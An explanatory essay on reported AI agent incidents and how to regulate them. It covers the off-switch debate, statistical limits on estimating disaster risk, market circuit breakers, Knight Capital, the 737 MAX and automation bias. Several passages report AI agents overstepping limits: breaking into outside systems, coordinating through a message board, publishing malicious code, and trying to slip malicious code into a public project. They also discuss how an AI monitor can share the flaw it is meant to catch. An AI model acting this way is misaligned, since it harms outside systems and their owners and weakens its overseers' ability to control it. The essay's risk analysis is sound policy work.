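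Gyges expects the danger from hacking to shrink. An AI system that can find a flaw in a program can also help fix it, and attackers can't use the flaw once it is fixed. Defenders also have more people and money than attackers. Gyges notes that there was one big incident in July and none since, and credits companies with watching their agents more closely.

That may be right, but the quiet period is too short to confirm it. Gyges wrote roughly four months after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic took seven months to discover that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems, so an incident from August or September could easily still be undiscovered.

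The harm was also low partly because of luck. In the British test, a volunteer refused the malicious code, but a different volunteer might have accepted it. The public record includes only agents that somebody caught, so it would show clumsy agents whether or not skilful ones exist. This limits Kapoor and Narayanan's point that the agents were bad at hiding.

Automated decisions about benefits have already harmed far more people than AI agents have. Someone can want to restrict those decisions and still accept everything Gyges says about hacking.

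### The off-switch

Gyges argues that people can always "just unplug the AI" because it needs electricity, hardware and constant human maintenance. Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could obtain its own power supply, spare parts and guarded warehouse, but considers today's systems nowhere near that. On this view, a so-called rogue AI is one that someone forgot to turn off or wasn't paying attention to.

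The records support Gyges about the off-switch itself, since AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But an off-switch is useful only once someone knows to use it, and the agents had been active for three days by the time they were stopped. OpenAI took even longer to notice what its own agents were doing.

The person must also want to press the stop button. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the alert of 27 June. In other cases, there is no time to press it. Uber's software sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg.

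Shutting down an agent also does not undo what it has already done. Fifteen outside systems ran the malicious program that Mythos 5 published, and shutting down the model would not have removed the program from them.

Future systems may be harder to switch off. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control would be impossible from those in which it would be possible but extremely costly. For example, a bank might rely on agents to process every payment. It could turn them off, but its customers might then be unable to pay their rent, so managers might hesitate for hours while the damage grew. Gruetzemacher argues that the impossible cases require people to invest in advance in limiting what an AI system could attack. AI systems' need for electricity makes the impossible cases look remote today, but it does much less to rule out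 the costly ones.

### Specific rules or no new rules

Most of these critics would accept some kind of limit on AI agents, although not all of their proposals would be legally binding.

| Critic | What they want | Would it be binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Liability, governance standards and investment in control | Liability would be |
| Gyges | Supervision like that of airlines, banks and power plants | It is in those industries |
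| Kaplan | Action on particular near-term risks | It depends on the action |
| Antani and Peña | Limited permissions and full logs for every agent | Not unless a law required them |

Anyone who opposes all new restrictions needs to show more than that the general threat is unproven. They could argue that companies will be careful anyway, as Gyges thinks most now are. Kapoor and Narayanan once had similar confidence but have withdrawn it. Voluntary promises can also be weak. OpenAI's rules commit it to "halt further development" of any model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified suitable safeguards. After the break-in, Platformer asked whether this now applied and got no answer. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August that it had found critical abilities in its Astra model and was slowing the release, which is a weaker step than halting development. The National Interest's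 *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) complains that barely anyone treated the break-in as a scandal, and calls for stronger federal oversight.

Another reason is that existing law may be enough. *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*, from the Technology Policy Institute with Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, makes the case for courts. Courts can act on a new kind of harm without waiting for a legislature. But they need a victim who knows what happened, and they usually act after the damage is done.

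A third reason is that broad restrictions can do harm. In their first essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that drastic policies designed for superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The Hugging Face break-in provided an example of a broad rule that unintentionally hindered defenders. Platformer reports that the Trump administration had made AI companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Hugging Face then found that it could not use the leading American models to investigate the attack, and turned to a Chinese one.

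That is a strong argument against a badly designed rule, but officials could keep the limit for the public and exempt security teams after checking their identity. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects to the premise. Even if AI changes the job market as slowly as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, it might still transform human life more than any earlier technology, and a policy based on the opposite assumption could also be a serious mistake.

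Whether a broad rule costs more than it saves therefore depends heavily on which failures count. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and prevents five break-ins that would each do $20 million of damage. It saves only $100 million, far less than it costs. If the rule also removed a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion, it would save another $2 billion a year on average and be well worth having. Unlike the break-ins, which can be counted, that chance has to be estimated, and critics of broad rules doubt that anyone can do so from the failures on record.

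## Can small failures show how likely a disaster is?

Small failures can rule out some estimates of how likely a disaster is and reveal which safeguards are weak, but they rarely give the probability itself. Both sides in the argument over autonomous systems tend to infer more than that from the same record. Some people treat the Hugging Face break-in as a warning and conclude that a much worse failure is likely, while others point to how little harm agents have done and conclude that one is unlikely. Both conclusions depend on an assumption about the relationship between common, minor failures and rare, severe ones, and a plausible change in that assumption can change the estimated probability a thousandfold.

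### What a clean record can rule out

The simplest case is a record with no disasters at all. Let p be the chance that a single trial, such as a mile driven or a task run, ends in disaster. If p is the same in every trial and no trial affects another, the chance of completing n trials without a disaster is:

(1 − p)^n

The next step is to find how large p could be before a clean record became surprising, which statisticians usually take to mean a chance below 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives:

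n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

After n trials without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a disaster per trial is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". The bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logs gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n. For example, 300 trials without a disaster are still consistent with a chance of 1 in 100 per trial.

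*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

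Waymo's cars had driven about 275 million miles by June 2026. Driving that far without a death would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers, and much safer cars could fail this test through bad luck. Cars with a fifth of the human death rate would have about a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance. A single death would raise the upper bound on the death rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, so Waymo would need roughly 435 million miles to show the same thing.

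Measuring a death rate takes far more driving than setting an upper limit on it. If driverless cars killed people at the human rate, a company would need 8.8 billion miles to measure that rate to within 20%. If they were 20% safer than human drivers, it would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the test fleet, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison would need only 161 million miles. Waymo's record is therefore much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot prove a car safe before it goes on sale. They recommended adding simulations and pilot schemes, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

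The same rule applies to AI agents. If a company tests a new agent in 300,000 runs and none ends in disaster, the chance of a disaster could still be as high as 3 in 300,000, or 1 in 100,000 per run. At that rate, up to 1,000 disasters could be expected if customers then run the agent 100 million times. To bring that limit down to one, the company would need 300 million test runs without a disaster, three times as many runs as its customers will make.

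The figure of 1,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. A forecast also needs an assumption about which failure rates were plausible before the tests. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, for instance, assumes that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. It would put the chance of disaster at 1 in 300,002 per run, or about 333 disasters in 100 million runs. But it would give the same estimate for an agent that books restaurants and one that controls a power station if both had the same clean record. The reason to think the restaurant agent is safer comes from what the two agents can do.

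### When one failure makes another more likely

The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant chance of failure, but both assumptions are often false for AI agents. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) make the same assumptions about workplace injuries in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*. They consider both reasonable over hundreds of thousands of working hours, since a roofer's fall in Denver does not cause another in Houston.

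Agents that run on the same model share its faults. Suppose an agent that pays a company's suppliers pays them twice on the night the clocks go back, when the hour after 1 a.m. repeats. The developer could run 300,000 tests in June without an error and never test that situation. In the autumn, every copy of the agent would make the mistake within the same hour. In a smaller example, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other.

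Agents can also influence each other directly, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board during the attack on Hugging Face. If a developer tests agents one at a time, even 300,000 clean runs don't test how a group behaves. If it tests them in 300 groups of 1,000, it has 300 trials of a group. Even if none of those trials ends in disaster, by the rule of three the chance of disaster could still be as high as 1% each time a group runs.

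Shared causes can disable backups too. In 1973, all three backup pumps at the Turkey Point 4 reactor in Florida failed to start automatically because nobody had installed the fuses in their starting circuits. Operators had to start them by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the case among the country's most serious near misses at reactors. If each of three pumps fails once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. If a mistake like the missing fuses disables all three once in 1,000 attempts, they will fail together about 1,000 times as often.

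An AI company that uses one AI system to monitor another can underestimate the risk that both fail if it multiplies their separate failure rates, because the same mistake can mislead both. The mistake that led Claude Mythos 5 to attack real systems, for example, would also have misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

The chance of failure also changes with each new model. Say a developer releases six versions of an agent in a year and each completes 50,000 clean runs. If all six had the same failure rate, the developer could pool the runs and claim an upper bound on that rate of 1 in 100,000. If only the newest version's runs count, the bound is about 1 in 17,000. The older runs are probably still relevant, since the versions have much in common, but there is no formula for how much weight to give them. Mythos 5.1 did severe harm less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation, but the next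 version could be worse again.

### Rare failures that do most of the harm

Another approach is to look at the size of the failures that have happened and work out how common much larger ones should be. The answer depends on how heavy the "tail" of the distribution is, meaning how slowly the probability falls as the harm grows. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else in the room. Wealth has a heavy one, since a single billionaire can own more than everyone else in a stadium. A standard formula for heavy tails is:

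P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

Here X is the harm from a failure, m is the smallest harm that counts, and a sets how quickly large harms become rare. The chance that a failure causes more than 1,000 times the smallest harm is (1/1,000)^a, which is one in 1,000 if a is 1 and one in a million if a is 2.

The table applies the formula to 5,000 imaginary failures a year, each of which costs at least $10,000:

| | a = 1 | a = 2 |
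|---|---|---|
| Half of failures cost less than | $20,000 | About $14,000 |
| Chance that a failure costs over $100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that a failure costs over $10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Failures costing over $10 million | 5 a year | 1 every 200 years |

A typical failure looks much the same in both columns, so someone who saw only a few ordinary cases could hardly tell which column applied. With more records, a statistician could estimate a, but small errors in a matter more when predicting how often larger harms occur. If the true value is 1, an estimate from 100 failures will usually fall between about 0.8 and 1.2. At 0.8, one failure in 250 does more than 1,000 times the smallest harm, and at 1.2 only one in 4,000 does. For harms more than a million times the smallest, the predicted frequencies differ by a factor of about 250. Catalogues built from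 news reports are also biased because they miss small failures more often than large ones, which makes large ones look more common than they are.

Averages can mislead in the opposite direction by understating the expected harm. If a is 1.1, half of all failures do less than 1.9 times the smallest harm, but a few enormous cases raise the average to 11 times the smallest harm. Most short periods will include none of those cases, so the observed average will be much lower than the true one. A few years of minor failures are therefore weak evidence that failures will stay minor.

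Nobody has shown that harm from AI follows this formula, which assumes that small and large harms come from the same process. There is good reason to doubt that all harms from AI do. An agent that can reach only one family's photographs cannot cause a blackout, so counting how often such agents delete photographs doesn't show how likely a blackout is. Estimating that would require studying agents with access to the electricity grid, and there may be too few of those to produce a useful count of failures.

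### Do minor accidents predict fatal ones?

Workplace safety researchers have argued for decades about whether small accidents predict large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that became known as the accident triangle. He claimed that of every 330 accidents, 300 caused no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. If the ratio were fixed and all the accidents had the same causes, a manager could predict major injuries by counting minor ones, and halve the major injuries by halving the other accidents.

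The ratio has varied. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* describes a later version of the triangle with ten minor injuries for each major one instead of 29. Heinrich's original data no longer exist in a form anyone can check. Critics also argue that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. For example, better gloves would prevent many cuts on a building site but not stop a crane from collapsing.

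The weaker claim that places with more minor accidents are more likely to have a death later could still be true. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) tested it on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012, checking whether the incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. They first looked at each type of incident alone, then accounted for the other types and for hours worked.

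| One more of these at a mine | Odds of a death the next year | After allowing for hours and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times as high | 1.37 times as high |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 times as high | No clear effect |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 times as high | No clear effect |
| Reportable incident without injury | 1.08 times as high | 1.02 times as high |

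Much of the apparent link came from the size of the mine. A mine with more workers has more twisted ankles and more deaths, even if its failure rate is no higher. After the adjustment for size, disabling injuries still predicted deaths, but ordinary injuries did not. Incidents in which nobody was hurt still had a small effect, perhaps because mines only have to report the kinds that could easily have killed someone, such as roof falls and gas explosions. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), which also used the mine regulator's data, again found that less severe incidents can predict deaths at a mine in a later year, though with significant caveats.

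Results from construction are less encouraging. Hallowell and colleagues analysed 17 years of injury data and found no discernible link between a company's rate of recordable injuries (broadly, those needing more than first aid) and its deaths. They also found that recordable injuries are too rare for most comparisons. A company with one injury in 200,000 working hours could have an underlying rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66 injuries per 200,000 hours, so if it has two in the next 200,000, its managers cannot tell whether the work has become more dangerous.

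National figures show a similar pattern. The American rate of recordable injuries fell from 8.5 per 200,000 hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, yet 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years, according to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*. The comparison is imperfect because the number of deaths, unlike the injury rate, also depends on how many people are working. Still, the safety report behind these figures recommends paying most attention to incidents that could have killed someone, instead of treating every near miss alike.

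For AI, these studies suggest that a count of all incidents is a poor guide to how likely a disaster is. A company that doubles its agents' workload should expect more botched spreadsheets and more break-ins, even if botched spreadsheets never lead to break-ins. A break-in where agents steal credentials is more like a roof fall in a mine. It is worth studying even if it did little damage, because it could have led to something worse.

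### How many barriers were left?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how close incidents came to disaster. When a nuclear plant reports a problem, analysts mark the equipment that failed as broken in a computer model of the plant. They then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to damage to the reactor's core. The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. It calls the event a significant precursor if the chance is at least one in 1,000. The NRC set up this programme after an expert group called for such analysis in 1978 and the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979.

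Most reports turn out to matter little. In 2024, American nuclear plants submitted 165, and the NRC dropped 141 after a first check. It identified ten precursors that year, nine from reports and one from an inspection, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the others, so the number of precursors alone is a poor measure of the total risk.

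The highest-scoring event was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the seal around some cables. One reactor lost all its emergency cooling systems, and staff had to cool it with pumps that normally did other jobs. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 40%. A list of outcomes would show only a fire and a safe shutdown.

The NRC's figures allow a rough test of the method. The chances of core damage for all the significant precursors from 1973 to January 1979 add up to about 0.9, so those events alone should have led to roughly one accident with core damage. One happened two months later, at Three Mile Island. The chances for the significant precursors from then until mid-2024 add up to only about 0.1, and no other American commercial reactor suffered core damage in that time. But one accident is a weak test, and the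 NRC calculated the early figures with hindsight. Browns Ferry and one other event also account for 0.7 of the 0.9, so an error in either estimate would change the total a lot.

An event with a low score can still deserve attention. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the NRC puts the chance of core damage at one in 1,000, far below Browns Ferry's. Eighteen months later, a stuck relief valve led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The score measures how close Davis-Besse came to disaster that day, but the same fault could do more damage at a plant where operators misread their instruments.

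Investigators could ask the same question about AI incidents. When an agent in the British test tried to add malicious code to a public software project, the main barrier left was the volunteer who refused it. Suppose one volunteer in five would have accepted the code, and malicious code like this would do serious harm one time in four once accepted. The attempt then had a 1 in 20 chance of causing serious harm. An agent that deletes a file with a reliable backup might have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each would count as one incident in a catalogue, but a precursor analysis would give the malicious code attempt 500 times the weight of the deletion.

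These numbers are invented, and the lack of real ones is the main obstacle to using the method for AI. Engineers have records of how often pumps fail, but nobody has comparable figures for how often volunteers accept malicious code. Agents are also harder to model than valves because an agent that is blocked can look for another way to proceed. If an agent had a 1 in 20 chance of doing serious harm through one software project, trying ten projects would raise the chance to about 40%, assuming the attempts were independent.

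### Shared fault or local fault?

People also disagree about whether an incident with one AI agent is evidence about others. Suppose there are two possible explanations for the Hugging Face break-in. The first, "shared fault", is that companies' training methods make agents inclined to break into other systems whenever that might help with a task. The second, "local fault", is that the unusual conditions of OpenAI's test caused the behaviour, and agents in ordinary use are not inclined to do it. Bayes' theorem gives how much the incident should change someone's belief in each explanation. The probabilities in this example are illustrative.

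Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the fault is shared and an 80% chance that it is local. They also think an incident like the break-in had a 50% chance of happening within the year if the fault was shared, but only a 10% chance if it was local. Out of 100 imaginary worlds, 20 have a shared fault, and the incident happens in ten of them. The other 80 have a local fault, and the incident happens in eight. Ten of the 18 worlds with an incident therefore have a shared fault, so the person should raise their estimate of a shared fault from 20% to about 56%.

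The incident has this effect only because it was five times as probable under one explanation as under the other. The table keeps the starting belief at 20% and changes how probable the incident was under a local fault:

| Chance of the incident if the fault is shared | Chance if the fault is local | Resulting belief in a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 71% |
| 50% | 10% | 56% |
| 50% | 40% | 24% |
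| 50% | 50% | 20% |

In the last row the incident is equally probable either way, so it is no reason to change one's mind, however alarming it was.

Much of the dispute over the break-in is about the second column. People who blame the conditions of OpenAI's test think those conditions made such a break-in likely, so they would choose a figure near 40%. People who suspect a shared fault would choose a lower figure, because some agents in the British test broke the rules without needing to. Researchers could reduce the disagreement by running the same agents under many different conditions and counting how often the agents attack.

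Starting beliefs also matter, so two people who agree on everything about the incident can still reach different conclusions. With the original figures of 50% and 10%, someone who began at 2% would end at about 9%, and someone who began at 60% would end at 88%.

Further incidents should change the result again, but only if they are separate pieces of evidence. One contractor's mistake made possible four break-ins by Claude models and one by a Meta model. If each incident is five times as likely with a shared fault as without one, counting these five and the Hugging Face case as six independent incidents would raise a 20% belief in that fault to more than 99.9%. Counting the contractor's five as one would raise it to 86%. The right answer is probably in between, because the five agents had the same opportunity but each still had to use it.

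The absence of incidents is also evidence. If agents everywhere were inclined to break into other systems, some should have done so during ordinary work. Anthropic's wider search of its records across many kinds of work found no further break-ins of similar severity. Suppose the chance of finding none was 30% if the fault was shared and 90% if it was local. The person whose estimate of a shared fault had reached 56% after the Hugging Face incident should then bring it back down to 29%. The drop would be smaller if the search could easily have missed a break-in, as Anthropic's first search did.

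Even someone sure that the fault is shared would still have to estimate how likely it is to lead to a disaster. If a shared fault meant a 2% chance of catastrophe within ten years and a local fault meant 0.1%, moving from 20% to 56% belief in a shared fault would raise the overall chance from about 0.5% to 1.2%. If a shared fault instead meant a 20% chance, the same change in belief would raise the overall chance from about 4% to 11%. The break-in is little help in choosing between 2% and 20%, because the right figure depends on what future agents will be able to do and how much access people will give them.

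## Do restrictions imposed after failures reduce harm, and what do they cost?

Most legal restrictions on AI are too recent for anyone to judge their effects, but stock trading and aviation have longer records of regulators restricting automated systems after major failures. Unlike modern AI, the systems that failed followed rules written by people and did not learn from data. But they acted faster than people could respond, as AI agents often do.

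### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares suddenly dropped by nearly 1,000 points, then partly recovered, ending the day 348 points down. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated with the futures regulator, the CFTC. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of their findings.

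Prices were already falling that afternoon because of Europe's debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. Each minute, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

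High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and were soon selling them to each other. If they sold 1,000 contracts back and forth around ten times, the program would count 10,000 contracts traded and sell another 900. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell 1.7% in about the same time.

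At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Some sellers held back, buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said its controls had worked as designed. It had an interest in saying so, but the regulators also credited the pause.

Individual shares had no common pause of this kind, and the fall was too small to trigger the circuit breaker for the whole market. Trading firms had their own automatic pauses, and many of these were triggered at about the same time. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together they removed buyers just as small investors' automatic sell orders arrived. Some shares sold for one cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes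 earlier.

The fund company's program was only part of the cause. Bart Chilton, a futures regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit." The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, less than half the net sales by long-term investors in those 13 minutes.

### Trading pauses and their side effects

Five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a rule that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. In April 2013 the exchanges began to replace this rule with price bands, which prevent trades too far above or below a share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Over 90% of the time, the price moves off the edge within five seconds, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan*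 (2019).

The price bands seem to have reduced the large, short-lived price swings they were meant to prevent. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found fewer of these swings under the bands than before 2010, when individual shares had no market-wide limits. Other market changes between the two periods could explain part of the difference.

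On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower amid fears about China's economy, and the bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses. More than 80% of the pauses involved exchange-traded products, mostly funds that people can buy and sell like shares, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy trace the pauses to a surge in trading and a shortage of firms willing to take the other side, which suggests that the pauses did not start the disruption.

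But the pauses may have prolonged the disorder. After each one, an exchange held an auction to set a new price. For securities priced above $50, NYSE Arca did not let the auction move the price by more than 1%. If panic had pushed a fund worth $75 down to $60, the auction could reopen it at $60.60 at most. Buyers would then push the price up to the top of its band, and trading would pause again. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60% of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. NYSE Arca later admitted in a Federal Register filing (2015) that its auction limits had been too narrow. The ICI, the investment fund industry's trade body, also blamed the exchanges' lack of a common procedure for restarting trading.

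The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 exchange-traded funds. Trading paused in 90 of them, including 50 that paused more than four times and one that paused 11 times. Three of the funds tracked the S&P 500, so their prices should have moved together. Two stayed fairly close to the index's futures price. The third paused twice, and between the pauses the gap between its buying and selling prices spiked to more than 250 times the usual size. The pauses may have driven traders away, but a fund that traders had already left was also more likely to pause.

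In November 2017 the exchanges changed how trading resumes after a pause. The security's main exchange must now hold an auction first, and it gradually widens the permitted price range if the auction needs more time. The exchanges reported that the new procedure worked well in the turbulent markets of February 2018, but they had not published a full analysis when the SEC made the price bands permanent in 2019. In May 2026 they asked to extend the bands to overnight trading, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

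Price bands can also do harm when nothing has gone wrong, because they can stop a price from adjusting to real news. In 2019 the SEC narrowed the bands for the first 15 minutes of the trading day. Past data suggested that the number of shares reaching a limit in that period could rise from 1.3 to 5.5 a day. The SEC accepted this risk because narrower bands would prevent more trades at mistaken prices.

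A badly designed pause can cause the panic it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused its stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. Investors who feared being locked in had a strong reason to sell before the market reached the second limit. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the government dropped the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the rule delayed price adjustments and increased volatility.

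Economists call this rush towards the limit the "magnet effect". Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive it from a model of the whole market and find support in trading data. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found no such effect, and trading calmed as prices neared the limit. Given these opposite results, a pause may not work the same way in every market.

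### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because one of its computers was running old code. The regulator had adopted a rule against this kind of accident almost two years earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the loss happened:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones, but left the code on its servers.
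2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused Power Peg's old on-switch. A technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell when to stop.
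5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers. This started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders, but its computers made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, required brokers to have controls that would block mistaken orders and orders beyond a set financial limit. Knight's compliance staff had decided that the company met the rule, but their review did not consider what would happen if the software that sent out orders malfunctioned. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. If the positions had built up at a steady rate, they would have passed $2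 million in less than a second.

People also had a chance to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the company had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight's main risk monitor did not show the account limits, so anyone watching it had to remember them.

Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small compared with the loss, which already gave other brokers a strong reason to install automatic limits.

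Nobody publishes a count of the disasters such restrictions have prevented, but one British case shows both their value and their gaps. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order for $444 billion. According to financial regulators, the bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

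### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. To make the plane handle like the older models, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

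On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew switched off the motors that moved the tail, reportedly on the advice of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. The next morning a different crew flew the same plane and did not find this remedy. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded by ordering airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the motors. In December its analysts estimated that, without a change to the plane, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 MCAS pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines plane, and 157 people died. According to the Ethiopian investigators, the crew had switched off the motors but then could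 not move the tail by hand.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within four seconds. A congressional inquiry found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator.

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later and kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree, activates only once per event, and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it back up. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator. No MAX had a fatal crash in the four years after the plane returned to service.

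The grounding and its aftermath cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, including compensation to airlines. If the redesign prevented the 15 crashes in the FAA's estimate, each with as many deaths as the average of the first two, it saved about 2,600 lives for less than $8 million each. US transport officials have used values of around $13 million per life when judging safety rules. This crude comparison likely overstates the grounding's benefits, since regulators probably wouldn't have waited for 15 more crashes before acting. But it also makes the delay look worse, because Boeing could have made the same changes before the first crash for far less.

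The redesign fixed MCAS but not Boeing's other weaknesses. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts, though everyone survived.

Engineers could trace MCAS's behaviour to particular rules, change them and test the result. Developers of AI agents usually cannot do this, as Anthropic found when it looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. An agent might also look for a way around a limit, whereas a share-selling program will not try to get around a price limit. These differences make automatic limits harder to build for agents, but they do not make it any safer to rely on a person's quick reactions.

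### Does human oversight work?

Human oversight is probably the most common restriction on automated decisions, and many recent AI laws require it. It depends on a person noticing when the computer is wrong. Experiments on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily, show that people often miss these errors.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each received 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73%, and the others scored 85%. Since the others had good advice on every case, the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Even so, the training did not enable doctors to correct all the errors.

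Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but only up to a point. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
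| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Suppose the most experienced group reviewed an AI system that was right 90% of the time. At these rates, their final answers would be right 78% of the time (0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 46%), so the hospital would do better to let the system decide alone. If the system were right only half the time, their review would raise accuracy from 50% to 64%. Real radiologists might adjust their trust as they learned how reliable the system was, but the example shows why human review does not always make a system safer.

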